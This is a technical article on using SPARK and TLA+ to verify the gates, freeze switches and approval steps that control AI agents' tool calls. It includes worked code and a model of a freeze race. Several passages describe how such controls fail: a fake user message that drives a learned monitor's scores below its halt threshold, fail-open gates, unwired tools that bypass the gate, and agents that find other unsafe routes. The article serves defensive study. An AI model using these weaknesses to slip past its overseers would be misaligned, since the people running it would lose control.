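# Verifying safety-critical software for AI systems with SPARK and TLA+

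## What can be verified in a system that contains AI

Formal verification uses mathematical reasoning, rather than sample runs, to show that a program or a model of a system has a stated property. Engineers use it where a fault would have serious consequences, such as in flight control or railway signalling. SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada, is used to verify code. Programmers attach contracts to their code, and a prover tries to show that the code meets them for every input. TLA+ is a language for describing a system's design as states and steps, and a model checker then checks the design by exploring the states it can reach. Neither is specific to AI, but both are relevant because an AI system that sends payments or moves a robot arm does so through ordinary software, which people know how to verify.

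*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the general procedure. A verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property. It returns yes or no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the property.

The property is all or part of the specification, which states precisely what the system must do. "Handle refunds sensibly" is too vague to verify. "No refund above 100 euros goes out without a recorded approval" is nearly precise enough, but someone must still define what counts as a recorded approval and when a refund has gone out. The verifier checks the system only against the property as written, so if the company meant 50 euros, a system that correctly enforces the 100-euro limit will still pass.

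### Testing and proof

A test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Edsger Dijkstra considered testing a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and testing them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform only a tiny fraction of those multiplications in its working life, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so it has to get all of them right. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none.

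A proof reasons about the text of a program, so it doesn't need to check each input separately. For example, a program might pay an invoice if the amount is at most a set limit and refuse it otherwise. If the program pays, the amount is within the limit, and if it refuses, no money leaves, so it never pays more than the limit. This argument needs only two cases, one for each branch of the program, even if there are infinitely many possible amounts.

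Testing becomes even less adequate as programs grow. Dijkstra points out that if each component of a program is correct with probability p, a program of N components is correct with a probability of roughly p to the power N. A program of a thousand components, each 99.9% likely to be correct, has about a 37% chance of being correct.

When a program can receive only a few different inputs, one can test them all, and the tests then amount to a proof, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes. This exception will matter for gates.

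### The learned model and the software around it

Little of this applies to a learned model such as a language model or an image classifier, whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted in training rather than from written instructions. Seshia and colleagues list the obstacles to verifying such a model. Nobody can write down a definition of which arrangements of pixels show a person. The model is huge and may change as it continues to learn. Its environment, such as a city street at rush hour, has too many features to list. Neither a SPARK contract nor a TLA+ model describes why a language model answers as it does, and research on proving properties of neural networks directly uses other tools.

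One recommendation is to leave the learned component unspecified and specify the system that contains it. For example, the requirement that a car keep a minimum distance from every object is easy to state and does not mention machine learning.

In an AI agent, a language model acts by calling tools such as a mail program or a payment service, and much other software runs between the model's output and its effect. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), an architecture proposal, lists policy engines, identity services and human approval points among the usual parts. The most important part for verification is the gate, ordinary non-learned software that allows or refuses each action the model proposes. A shutdown or freeze switch stops everything at once. An approval step holds an action until a person has decided, and an audit log keeps a record that nobody should be able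 to rewrite. The TLA+ model in *Pramana* (2026), a protocol for verifying claims in networks of agents, includes such a log as an append-only list. A robot also has motor controllers, which turn a commanded movement into electric current, and firmware, the software stored permanently in the device.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) defines a gate, in its simplest form, as a function that takes the tool's name, the arguments and the current state of a database, and returns either allow or reject. The function calls no language model and writes nothing.

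A proof about a gate that checks a learned model's tool calls treats the model as part of the environment and assumes that it may propose any action at any moment. Seshia and colleagues warn that assumptions this loose can be useless in traffic, where they produce many false alarms. These assumptions cause little trouble at a gate, where the model can only submit a tool name and some arguments. The proof holds however the model behaves, even if it is confused, hijacked by an attacker or replaced next year. For the same reason, it cannot show whether an allowed action was wise.

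Some developers also put a learned check in the path, but proofs about the software don't cover that check's judgments. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a research deployment in which a language model scores each tool call from a scale of 10, and a score of 3 or more halts the call until a person decides. When the developers attacked their own system with a fake user message, the average score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the score fell below the threshold. Developers can use SPARK and TLA+ to prove that the software halts every call with a score of 3 or more, but not that a harmful call will get such a score.

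*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves that no gatekeeper can sort all programs by their behaviour if agents may submit arbitrary code. Exact sorting is possible over finite models, so it is possible for a gate that judges only calls to a fixed list of tools, with arguments of limited size.

### Safety, liveness and failing closed

Specifications for this software include both safety and liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example that no action runs while the freeze is on. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every proposed action eventually gets a verdict.

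Safety and liveness properties need different treatment because of how they are defined. Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, treats a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states. A property is a safety property if a run satisfies it exactly when every finite beginning of the run does, where a beginning counts as a run that halts there. Any run that violates a safety property therefore has a shortest beginning that already violates it, and the violation occurs at the last step of that beginning. A property is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies it, so no finite log can refute a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

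The terms "safety" and "liveness" can mislead. "The log never loses an entry" is a safety property, even though losing an entry need not harm anyone. "The robot arm eventually comes to rest after an emergency stop" is a liveness property, even though it protects people near the arm. Adding a deadline, say 100 milliseconds, makes it a safety property, because a violation can then be identified at a specific step, when the deadline has passed and the arm is still moving. The programming newsletter Computer Things classes all such real-time requirements as safety properties.

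A gate that refuses every action satisfies every rule of the form "no action runs unless", so a gate can meet a specification that covers only safety and still be useless. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) states four safety clauses for approval, rejection, resumption and cancellation in agent software. Khan deliberately leaves out the liveness clause that every held action eventually gets a decision, because a person makes that decision and no software can guarantee that the person will.

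Failing closed is a safety property. A gate fails closed if it refuses the action whenever a check is missing, unfinished or in error. For example, if the service that looks up spending limits crashes, the payment does not go out. The opposite is failing open. *CWE-636*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as a design that responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than necessary, typically to keep the product working and reduce support costs. Error handling deserves attention. *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services*, an article by the company's engineers, cites a 2014 finding by Yuan and colleagues that mishandled nonfatal errors triggered 92% of the catastrophic failures in the distributed systems they examined.

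The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* fail open by design. If one of them crashes, the original call goes ahead, so bugs in the gates do not block legitimate work. This is hard to defend unless a wrong action is easy to undo. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a gate for robots controlled by language models, fails closed. It refuses an action if the mission has expired, a field is missing, the data is stale or the policy checker crashes. An outage of the gate, the clock or the network can therefore stop the mission. So that emergency actions do not have to wait for a broken gate, the design authorises a few in advance under a separate, narrow policy, such as stopping motion or releasing dangerous force.

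### A gate with three checks and a freeze switch

Suppose an agent pays invoices. Before each payment, a gate checks that the requester is entitled to make the request, that the amount is within the limit, and that the recipient is on an approved list. Each check returns pass, deny, error (it broke down) or pending (it has not finished). An operator can also turn on a freeze switch at any time. A payment may run only if all three checks pass and the freeze is off. This rule also blocks the payment when a check is in error or pending, because that check has not passed. The gate therefore fails closed, provided the software follows the rule. Mindburn, a developer of control software for agents, publishes a TLA+ model of a similar gate with six components.

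The decision depends on three checks with four possible results each and a switch with two positions. This makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 128 combinations, exactly one of which permits the action. Testing all 128 is easy and shows whether the software combines the results correctly, but not whether each check computes its own result correctly. For example, if the second check adds the new amount to the total so far and compares the sum with the limit, using signed 32-bit numbers, there are 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. One of those pairs is two billion and two billion, whose sum does not fit into a signed 32-bit number. In languages where arithmetic wraps around, the result is about minus 295 million, which is under any sensible limit, so the check passes. SPARK is suited to verifying claims about the result of a calculation like this one,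 which has far too many possible inputs to test.

But a forbidden payment can go out even when every calculation is right. Suppose all three checks pass while the freeze is off, so the gate allows the payment, and the operator then turns on the freeze before the money leaves. Each piece of code handles its inputs correctly, but the payment still goes out during the freeze. Similarly, the gate might start on a second invoice before clearing the results of the first, so that an old "pass" counts for a new recipient. Both faults lie in the order of events, and the number of possible orders grows quickly. If one payment involves six events in a fixed sequence, two simultaneous payments can interleave in 924 ways and three in about 17 million. TLA+ has a model checker that works through these possibilities automatically.

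Harmful orderings of events do occur in software that people use. Khan examined five agent frameworks, which are libraries for building agents, that offer an approval step before an action. In all five, while one action waited for approval, another action from the same step could go ahead, so a person who clicked "reject" might find the thing already done. Other harmful orderings involve many steps. *PaxosLease Revisited* (2026) reports model checks of a protocol for leases, which are time-limited rights that only one computer may hold at a time. Four of the seven timing configurations let two computers hold the same lease, in runs of 25 to 27 states that a tester would find only by luck. The software's default timing values passed when timeouts took effect promptly but failed when they took effect late.

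### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof about code covers every input, provided the proof tool's assumptions hold. Amazon's engineers used Kani, a tool for the Rust language with a purpose similar to SPARK's, on Firecracker, which runs customers' virtual machines. They proved key properties of the boundary between customer and host for anything the customer's machine might attempt. A similar proof for the payment gate would show that, whatever the amounts and names, the code never returns "allow" unless the three checks have passed and the freeze is off. It would not by itself rule out a freeze that arrives a moment later.

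A model check covers every order of events within a finite model. It provides evidence about the design, but the code may differ from the design. Mindburn states that its model does not establish the correctness of the production code. The model also leaves out timing and concurrency, which are a sizeable part of the ordering question. OpenClaw, an open-source agent project, likewise states that its TLA+ models do not verify its full implementation.

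Recorded runs can provide evidence that code follows its formal model. Amazon's engineers compare logs from testing and live operation with a formal model of the same system and look for any run that the model does not allow. Khan, who also built a gate, compared a model of it with the deployed code over 12 million operations and found no disagreement. Khan rightly presents this as evidence rather than proof, since 12 million operations are still a sample.

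Whether every action passes through the gate depends on how the system is put together and has to be established separately. If a developer forgets to connect a single tool to the gate, that tool bypasses it, even if the gate itself is flawless. Khan's remedy is to have the operating system block every network connection from the tools except the one to the gate. This covers payments and e-mail but not, for example, files that another program reads. *AuthGuard-R* likewise requires that a robot's controller not carry out the language model's raw command when the gate has crashed.

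Only measurement can show whether the agent then does its work safely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies and finds that the guarantees from run-time checks cover only single steps or short stretches of a task. In one study, 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks were completed both safely and correctly, because the agents found other unsafe routes. Later work may well change that figure, since it comes from a single study and Dantas and colleagues give the lowest grade of certainty to seven of their nine main claims.

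## What a SPARK proof establishes

SPARK began in the mid-1980s, when a team at the University of Southampton, after modest success verifying a subset of Pascal, decided to build a verification system for safety-critical software. Chapman, Dross and colleagues (2024), who represent SPARK's development team, recount this history in *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness*. The Southampton team chose Ada partly because an Ada module has two parts, a specification and a body, which gives contracts an obvious place. Ada programmers also routinely declare number types with exact ranges, which a prover can use. In the early 1990s the Eurofighter Typhoon programme selected SPARK for all its Risk Class 1 systems. Provers and computers were weak then, so the programme's engineers at first used only the restricted language and data-flow analysis. Ada 2012 later made contracts part of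 Ada itself. SPARK's developers then redesigned the language from scratch and released it in 2014 as SPARK 2014, which they have extended every year since.

### The payment gate's decision step

The payment gate described earlier ends by combining three check results and the freeze switch into one verdict. In SPARK, the specification of that step could look like this:

```ada
package Gate with SPARK_Mode is
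   type Check_Result is (Pass, Deny, Error, Pending);
   type Check_Index is range 1 .. 3;
   type Results is array (Check_Index) of Check_Result;

   function Decide (R : Results; Frozen : Boolean) return Boolean with
     Global => null,
     Post   => Decide'Result =
       (not Frozen and (for all I in Check_Index => R (I) = Pass));
end Gate;
```

`Post` introduces the postcondition, which must hold whenever the function returns. `Decide'Result` is the value the function returns. The equals sign means the function returns true exactly when the freeze is off and all three results are Pass. If the postcondition only required those conditions when the function returns true, a function that always refuses would satisfy it. `Global => null` means the function uses no variables besides its two parameters. There is no precondition, because the gate needs an answer for every input.

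The body goes through the results and refuses as soon as it finds one that is not Pass:

```ada
package body Gate with SPARK_Mode is
   function Decide (R : Results; Frozen : Boolean) return Boolean is
   begin
      if Frozen then
         return False;
      end if;
      for I in Check_Index loop
         if R (I) /= Pass then
            return False;
         end if;
         pragma Loop_Invariant
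           (for all K in Check_Index'First .. I => R (K) = Pass);
      end loop;
      return True;
   end Decide;
end Gate;
```

### What SPARK leaves out of Ada

GNATprove, SPARK's analysis tool, can reason about a program only if every line has one definite meaning, and full Ada doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a call passes F(X) and G(X) as parameters, and F changes a variable that G reads. Ada leaves the order of evaluation to the compiler, so the same source can give two different results. SPARK therefore bars side effects in expressions, except in calls to specially marked functions, which are allowed only in a few places.

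Similar trouble arises when one variable has two names. An assignment to one name also changes the value of the other, and a prover would have to allow for this at every assignment. The usual cause is pointers, variables that hold the address of other data, which SPARK did not allow until 2019. It now allows them under an ownership rule like the Rust language's, by which only one pointer at a time may modify a given piece of memory. Chapman and colleagues explain that programmers can build lists and trees this way, but not doubly linked lists or other structures with cycles or sharing.

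AdaCore, which develops GNATprove with Capgemini Engineering, lists the smaller exclusions in the *Language Restrictions* chapter of its user's guide. SPARK excludes backward jumps because they create loops that a prover must identify and treat specially. It also excludes types that make the compiler insert hidden calls, because there is no source line on which to report a problem with such a call. Functions must always return, since proofs treat them as mathematical functions with a value for every permitted input. A payment gate's decision code needs hardly any of the excluded features, but a network library may well need them, and then it stays in full Ada or another language, where GNATprove does not analyse it.

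### From source code to formulas

GNATprove begins with flow analysis, which tracks how data can move through the code but ignores its values. It finds variables that the program might read before setting them. It also compares the variables that each subprogram (Ada's word for a function or procedure) uses with those its contract permits. If someone later makes `Decide` read a "maintenance mode" variable, flow analysis will report a violation of `Global => null`. Because it ignores values, it also raises false alarms, for example when the program sets a variable under some condition and reads it only under the same condition.

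Proof comes next, and AdaCore's *SPARK Architecture, Quality Assurance and Maturity* describes the programs that carry it out. The front end of GNAT, an Ada compiler, parses the source, and GNAT2Why translates it into the language of Why3, a verification platform developed mainly by the French research institute Inria. Why3 generates the proof obligations, logical formulas that must hold if the code is to meet its contracts and run without errors. It passes them to SMT solvers, programs that decide automatically whether certain logical formulas can be satisfied. GNATprove mostly uses the SMT solvers Alt-Ergo, Z3 and cvc5, plus a constraint solver called COLIBRI.

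As they run, Ada programs normally check for many errors, such as an out-of-range array index. AdaCore's *Introduction* to the SPARK reference manual requires a proof obligation for every such check, and switching the check off in the compiled program does not remove the obligation. Contracts and assertions add further obligations.

For example, the last line of `Decide` returns True. At that point the freeze is off and, given the loop invariant, all three results are Pass. The obligation is:

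> If Frozen = False and R(1) = R(2) = R(3) = Pass, then True = (not Frozen and all three results are Pass).

The solver looks for values that make the "if" part true and the "then" part false. None exist here, so the obligation holds. When such values exist, the solver can often produce them, and GNATprove tries to turn them into a counterexample for the program. This conversion is not straightforward, according to *Counterexamples from Proof Failures in SPARK*, because the solver's values belong to the formula and not directly to the program. *How the Analyzer can Help the User Help the Analyzer* describes the 2021 version of GNATprove's counterexample feature, which shows the variables' values at successive points in the subprogram.

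Sometimes the solvers find neither a proof nor a counterexample. According to AdaCore's *How to Investigate Unproved Checks*, the code or the assertion may be wrong, a contract or invariant may be missing, or the property may be true but too hard for the solvers, which is common with multiplication, division and floating-point numbers. An unproved check is therefore not evidence of a bug by itself, and the programmer has to find out which case applies. Using several solvers helps. Chapman and colleagues report that most obligations can be proved by more than one solver, but a small percentage can be proved by only one, which on a large project means hundreds or thousands.

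### The loop and its obligations

A solver cannot follow a loop through an unknown number of rounds. The programmer therefore supplies a loop invariant, a condition that holds every time execution reaches a given point in the loop. In `Decide` the invariant is that all results up to the current one are Pass. GNATprove then has to establish the following:

- The invariant holds in the first round. Execution reaches it only if R(1) has passed the test just above, so R(1) is Pass.
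- If the invariant held in one round, it holds in the next. The earlier results were all Pass, and the new one has just passed the same test.
- The postcondition holds at the `return` under the freeze. Frozen is true, so the right-hand side of the postcondition is false, and so is the returned value.
- The postcondition holds at the `return` inside the loop. One result is not Pass, so the right-hand side is false again.
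- The postcondition holds at the last `return`, by the argument above.
- Every index into the array lies between 1 and 3, and the function terminates. Both follow easily from the types and the form of the loop.

The first two obligations form a proof by induction, so they cover any number of rounds. AdaCore's *How to Write Loop Invariants* works through a function with the same structure, which searches an array for a value. Its loop invariant is that the value has not been found so far, and GNATprove proves all the function's checks automatically.

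`Decide` could do without the invariant because it has only three results to check. GNATprove unrolls simple loops into separate steps if they have fewer than 20 iterations and no invariant. A list of 20 or more checks, or one of unknown length, does need the invariant.

### A faulty body and a weak contract

Suppose the programmer thinks of the gate as something that stops denied payments, and so tests for Deny:

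```ada
if R (I) = Deny then
   return False;
end if;
```

If the invariant stays as it was, GNATprove cannot prove it. If the programmer changes the invariant to match the new test ("no result so far is Deny"), GNATprove can prove it but cannot prove the postcondition at the last `return`. The postcondition is false for the input `Frozen = False` with results Pass, Error, Pass. The function returns True even though one check returned Error, so the gate fails open.

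This body gives the wrong answer for 26 of the 128 possible inputs. It allows a payment whenever the freeze is off and each result is Pass, Error or Pending. That covers 27 combinations, only one of which should be allowed. A programmer who tested it with only Pass and Deny would not find the bug.

Now suppose the contract contains the same misunderstanding, so that it requires only that any Deny leads to a refusal:

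```ada
Post => (if (for some I in Check_Index => R (I) = Deny)
         then not Decide'Result);
```

The faulty body meets this contract. It returns True only after the loop has found no Deny, and in that case the contract requires nothing. GNATprove would report every check as proved, even though the gate would still pay out when the fraud check has crashed. The weak contract doesn't mention the freeze either, so GNATprove would also prove a body that ignores the switch.

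### When the inputs cannot be listed

A tester can run `Decide` on all 128 inputs, and that may be easier to explain to an auditor than a proof. The check that compares spending with a limit has far too many inputs to test them all.

In SPARK, the expression `Total + Amount <= Limit` on 32-bit integers produces an obligation to prove that the sum is at most 2,147,483,647. The obligation fails for the earlier example of two billion plus two billion. One remedy is to write `Amount <= Limit - Total` and add a precondition that `Total` lies between 0 and `Limit`. The subtraction then always gives a number between 0 and `Limit`, and the proof covers every amount and every total that the precondition permits. A postcondition that contains `Total + Amount` can also overflow, and AdaCore recommends a library of unbounded integers for such cases.

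If the number of checks also grew to fifty, with four possible results each, there would be about 10³⁰ combinations, but the contract and invariant of `Decide` would hardly change. However, a function that accepts a list of any length also accepts an empty one, and "all results are Pass" is true of an empty list because it contains no result other than Pass. So if a configuration error removes every check, the gate will allow every payment while the freeze is off and still satisfy its contract. Requiring at least one result would rule out the empty list, and requiring one for each named check would be better, but the proof will not reveal that either requirement is missing.

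### Relying on the contract alone

GNATprove analyses each subprogram separately. At each call, it must prove the called subprogram's precondition and may then assume its postcondition. It doesn't use the called subprogram's body unless the subprogram is simple, local and has no contract. In that case it may substitute the body for the call, as AdaCore's *Proof of Program Integrity* illustrates.

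Suppose a procedure `Send` pays the invoice, and its precondition is that the freeze is off and all three results are Pass. The calling code runs `Send` only if `Decide` has returned True. With the full postcondition on `Decide`, the precondition follows immediately, because True means exactly what `Send` requires. With the weak postcondition, the precondition can't be proved, because the results Pass, Error, Pass are consistent with everything the caller may assume. A precondition on the payment procedure can therefore expose a weak contract on a function called earlier, provided somebody has written the precondition and the calling code is in SPARK.

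This modular approach keeps the formulas small and lets a team rewrite the body of `Decide` without proving its callers again. It requires some extra writing, since any fact a caller needs must appear in a contract even if it is obvious from the code.

The condition "all three results are Pass" now appears in two contracts. A programmer would probably define it once as a ghost function. Ghost code exists only for contracts and proofs. GNATprove checks that it cannot affect what the program does, and the compiler can leave it out of the finished program. Harder proofs also use ghost code, sometimes a lot of it, to supply intermediate steps that the solvers cannot find. Chapman and colleagues mention a library of red-black trees, a kind of sorted data structure, whose contracts were twice as long as the code and whose ghost code was five times as long as the code. They also admit that such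 proofs are fragile. After a change to the code or to GNATprove, there may be an obligation that no solver can still prove, and somebody then has to repair the proof.

### Five levels of assurance

"Proved in SPARK" can therefore mean very different things. AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice* distinguishes five levels, each including the ones before it. The last column of the table applies them to the faulty body that tests only for Deny.

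| Level | What GNATprove has established | The faulty `Decide` |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code keeps to the SPARK subset | Accepted |
| Bronze | No reads of uninitialised variables, no unintended use of global variables | Accepted |
| Silver | No run-time errors, such as overflow or an index out of range | Accepted |
| Gold | Selected key properties hold | Accepted if the property is only "any Deny means refuse" |
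| Platinum | The code meets contracts that cover all its functional requirements | Rejected |

Silver is AdaCore's default target for critical software. It rules out the buffer overflows and integer overflows that attackers often use to take control of a program. It also takes comparatively little effort, because GNATprove typically proves 95% to 98% of the run-time checks automatically, according to AdaCore. Silver is not enough for a gate, because a function that allows every payment can also be free of run-time errors. GNATprove runs with the same settings at silver and gold, so the two levels differ only in the contracts that people have written. A reader therefore has to check the postconditions of a "SPARK-proved" gate to know what it guarantees.

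AdaCore describes platinum level as rare because of its cost. That is true of whole applications, but the decision step of a gate is small and its full requirement fits on two lines. `Decide` with its original contract is at platinum level. The checks that supply its inputs may be much harder to bring to that level. For example, a check that "the requester is entitled to make this request" would first need an exact definition of entitlement.

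### What the proof takes for granted

A proof has a trust base, which is everything the proof relies on but does not establish. The largest part is usually the specification. In AdaCore's experience, when an assertion fails at run time, the assertion is wrong as often as the code is. A contract that requires too much is noticed because the proof fails, but one that requires too little produces no message, which is one way a defect can remain after a complete proof.

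Programmers can also use `pragma Assume` to add facts that GNATprove accepts without proof. AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team* gives the example of a clock counter that cannot overflow because the device never runs for long enough. In the payment gate, a programmer might assume that the recorded total never exceeds the limit. If a database error breaks that assumption, the proof of the limit check no longer applies. Programmers can also mark a check as justified, with a written reason. According to AdaCore's *How to View GNATprove Output*, GNATprove's summary counts these justified checks in a separate column. That column does not include checks that were proved only because of an assumption, so reviewers need to look for the assumptions separately.

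One bad justification can hide more than one fault. When GNATprove analyses a line, it assumes that all earlier checks on the path to that line have succeeded. If the same assertion appears twice in a row, it may report the first as unproved and the second as proved. If a programmer justifies the first message as a false alarm when the assertion can in fact fail, GNATprove will not warn about later checks that depend on it.

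The proof also depends on code outside SPARK. If the fraud check is a C program or a web service, GNATprove assumes that it meets the contract declared for it in SPARK. By default, GNATprove also assumes that values from outside code are valid for their type, but a faulty service could send a byte that matches none of the four values of `Check_Result`. AdaCore warns that an invalid value invalidates any proof about it. A safer gate would therefore receive the raw byte as a number and convert any unrecognised value to `Error` before calling `Decide`.

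GNATprove analyses source code, so its results hold for the compiled program only if the compiler translates the source correctly and uses the settings that the analysis assumed. GNATprove also doesn't predict whether the program will run out of memory, which needs a separate analysis. SPARK contracts are executable and a violated one stops the program, so running integration tests with contracts switched on gives some evidence on both points.

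GNATprove and its solvers may have bugs as well. AdaCore keeps a file of known problems for each release and tags the soundness bugs, which can hide a real fault in the user's program. GNATprove's developers have used Coq, a separate proof assistant, to check that the basic theories behind the translation are consistent. An optional setting makes GNATprove look for code that it wrongly considers unreachable, a typical symptom of contradictory assumptions. A soundness bug does harm only if it hides a fault in the program, so for a small gate it seems less dangerous than a weak contract or a careless assumption.

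The chipmaker NVIDIA's *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions* assigns each assumption on this list to a step in the company's development process. An automatically enforced rule bans floating-point numbers, so the assumption about floating-point hardware does not apply. For subprograms that must return, the process forbids memory allocation that is hard to predict, and engineers check the remaining memory use separately. Colleagues review every justified check and every use of `pragma Assume`. A developer of gates could copy this procedure. Without a similar one, a claim of "all checks proved" is hard to evaluate.

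### Several tasks at once

Everything so far concerns one call at a time. A working gate handles several payments at once, and an operator may turn on the freeze at any moment, so the gate needs several tasks, which are parts of a program that run concurrently. SPARK permits tasks only under two restrictive sets of rules, the Ravenscar profile and the somewhat looser Jorvik profile.

Under these profiles, SPARK guarantees that a program has no data races, in which two tasks access the same unprotected data at the same time and at least one of them changes it. Tasks may share only objects with built-in protection, and GNATprove enforces this. Other timing errors remain possible. AdaCore's *Concurrency and Ravenscar Profile* gives the example of two tasks that each copy a shared counter, add one to the copy and write it back. If both copy the counter before either writes, one addition is lost.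 GNATprove reports no error, because each individual read and write is safe.

The remedy is a protected object, which holds data together with the operations on it and lets only one task at a time change the data. If incrementing the counter is one of these operations, no increment is lost. But a task that checks that the counter is below its maximum and then calls the operation can still push it over the maximum, because another task may increment it between the check and the call. To prevent this, the check and the increment have to be in a single protected operation.

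The freeze has the same problem. `Decide` receives `Frozen` as a parameter, which is a copy of the switch's value at the time of the call. The precondition of `Send` also refers to that copy, so even a complete proof does not rule out the late freeze described earlier.

A protected object can narrow the gap. It would hold the switch and a list of started payments, and a single operation would check that the freeze is off and add the payment to the list. Either the freeze comes first and the gate refuses the payment, or the payment is already on the list when the freeze arrives. The transfer cannot happen inside this operation, because a task may not wait inside a protected object and a bank can take a while to reply. A payment that started just before the freeze will therefore still go out just after it. Somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable, and SPARK cannot help with that decision.

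Tasks can also deadlock, each waiting for an object that another has locked. AdaCore's overview of SPARK's guarantees includes freedom from deadlock without qualification, but its chapter on concurrency limits the claim to programs on a single processor core. The Ravenscar profile requires a protocol that raises a task's priority while it holds a lock to at least that of any other task that uses the same object. On a single core, none of those other tasks can then run until the lock is free, so none can get stuck waiting for it. On several cores they can run at the same time, so the argument no longer holds. NVIDIA's process avoids protected objects and leaves concurrency to the design of the surrounding system.

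Contracts describe the state when a subprogram starts and when it returns. AdaCore acknowledges that properties of whole runs may be hard to express this way. Some of these properties can be restated as properties of data. For example, if each check result includes the number of its invoice, `Send` can require that the numbers match, so an old "pass" no longer counts for a new recipient.

This does not work for liveness properties. The nearest thing in SPARK is a proof that a subprogram terminates. Under Ravenscar, however, tasks run forever. Whether every proposed payment eventually gets a verdict depends on whether the task that handles it keeps getting scheduled, and no SPARK contract can express that. A proof of termination also sets no time limit, so a `Decide` that took an hour to answer would still satisfy its contract.

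## What a TLA+ model check establishes

Unlike a SPARK contract, which covers a single call, a TLA+ specification covers whole runs of a system, including runs that never end. It can therefore express rules about the order of events, such as "no payment goes out after the freeze".

TLA+ grew out of Leslie Lamport's work on concurrent algorithms, in which several processes run at once. In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport (2025) recalls starting to write such algorithms around 1973 and soon finding them hard to get right. Around 1975, Lamport and a few others began to extend existing methods of proving programs correct to concurrent programs. By about 1990, Lamport could write a whole algorithm as one formula in the Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA), which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. By about 1995, Lamport had designed TLA+, a full language for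 engineers based on TLA. Engineers' TLA+ specifications are usually 200 to 2,000 lines long, and nearly all of those lines are ordinary mathematics.

### States, steps and runs

A state gives a value to every variable in the model. A run, which TLA+ users call a behaviour, is an infinite sequence of states. If the system stops, its last state repeats forever.

A specification needs an initial condition, usually named Init, which describes the states in which a run may start, and a next-step relation, usually named Next, which describes which states may follow each state. Next is made up of actions, formulas that relate the values of variables before a step to their values after it. A prime marks the value afterwards, so x' = x + 1 is true of any step that increases x by one. Unlike an assignment in a program, this formula leaves all other variables free to change, so a specification also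 has to state which variables stay the same. Lamport describes the use of actions inside temporal formulas as the new idea in *The Temporal Logic of Actions*, the paper that introduced TLA.

Init and Next combine into one formula:

> Init ∧ □[Next]_vars

The symbol ∧ means "and", □ means "always", and vars is the list of the model's variables. [Next]_vars is true of a step that either satisfies Next or leaves every variable in vars unchanged, which is called a stuttering step. The whole formula is therefore true of exactly those runs that start in a permitted state and in which every step satisfies Next or is a stuttering step.

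Lamport explains the need for stuttering with a clock. Suppose a specification of a clock with hours and minutes required the minutes to change at every step. A clock that also shows seconds would violate it, even if its hours and minutes were correct, because 59 of every 60 steps change only the seconds. If the specification allows stuttering, meaning steps that leave the hours and minutes unchanged, it fits both clocks. Likewise, a specification of a payment gate remains true while a mail program runs on the same computer. However, allowing stuttering also permits a run in which the gate never does anything.

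### A model of the freeze

The late freeze described earlier fits into a very small model. It has one payment, whose phase is idle, checked or done, and a switch that the operator can turn on once. `Check` stands for all three of the gate's checks passing. In TLA+'s plain-text notation, `==` introduces a definition, `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", and `[]` means "always".

```tla
---- MODULE Gate ----
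VARIABLES phase, frozen
vars == <<phase, frozen>>

Init == phase = "idle" /\ frozen = FALSE

Check == /\ phase = "idle" /\ frozen = FALSE
         /\ phase' = "checked" /\ frozen' = frozen

Freeze == /\ frozen = FALSE
          /\ frozen' = TRUE /\ phase' = phase

Execute == /\ phase = "checked"
           /\ phase' = "done" /\ frozen' = frozen

Next == Check \/ Freeze \/ Execute
Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars
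====
```

`Check` requires the freeze to be off, but `Execute` requires only that the payment has passed its checks. With three phases and two positions of the switch there are six possible states. All six are reachable, and apart from stuttering there are six steps between them:

| Before the step | Action | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| idle, not frozen | Check | checked, not frozen |
| idle, not frozen | Freeze | idle, frozen |
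| checked, not frozen | Freeze | checked, frozen |
| checked, not frozen | Execute | done, not frozen |
| checked, frozen | Execute | done, frozen |
| done, not frozen | Freeze | done, frozen |

The fifth row contains the fault. In the run Check, Freeze, Execute, the payment goes out after the operator has stopped everything.

The AI agent is again part of the environment, so the model allows a check whenever the gate is idle and unfrozen. The operator appears only as the action `Freeze`. In larger models, it helps to keep such outside actions apart from the system's own. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) models the protocols through which AI agents communicate. It separates the actions of the protocol, its environment and an attacker, so that each counterexample shows whether the failure requires an attack.

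### How TLC searches

TLC, the standard model checker for TLA+, puts the initial states in a queue. It then takes the first state from the queue, computes every state that can follow it, and checks each one against the user's properties. TLC adds any state it has not already found to the back of the queue. The search ends when the queue is empty or a property fails.

TLC searches breadth-first, so it reaches every state two steps from the start before any state three steps away. The first safety violation it finds therefore has the shortest possible run leading to it, although a slightly longer run can occasionally come first when TLC uses several processor threads. Short counterexamples are useful because an engineer has to read them and work out what went wrong.

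*TLC Model Checker*, an overview taken from Markus Kuppe's master's thesis, describes how TLC handles large models. TLC records how it reached each state so that it can trace a path back to the start when it finds a violation. It moves this record and most of the queue of unexplored states to disk, which leaves memory for the set of states already found. If that set outgrows memory, TLC continues on disk but much more slowly.

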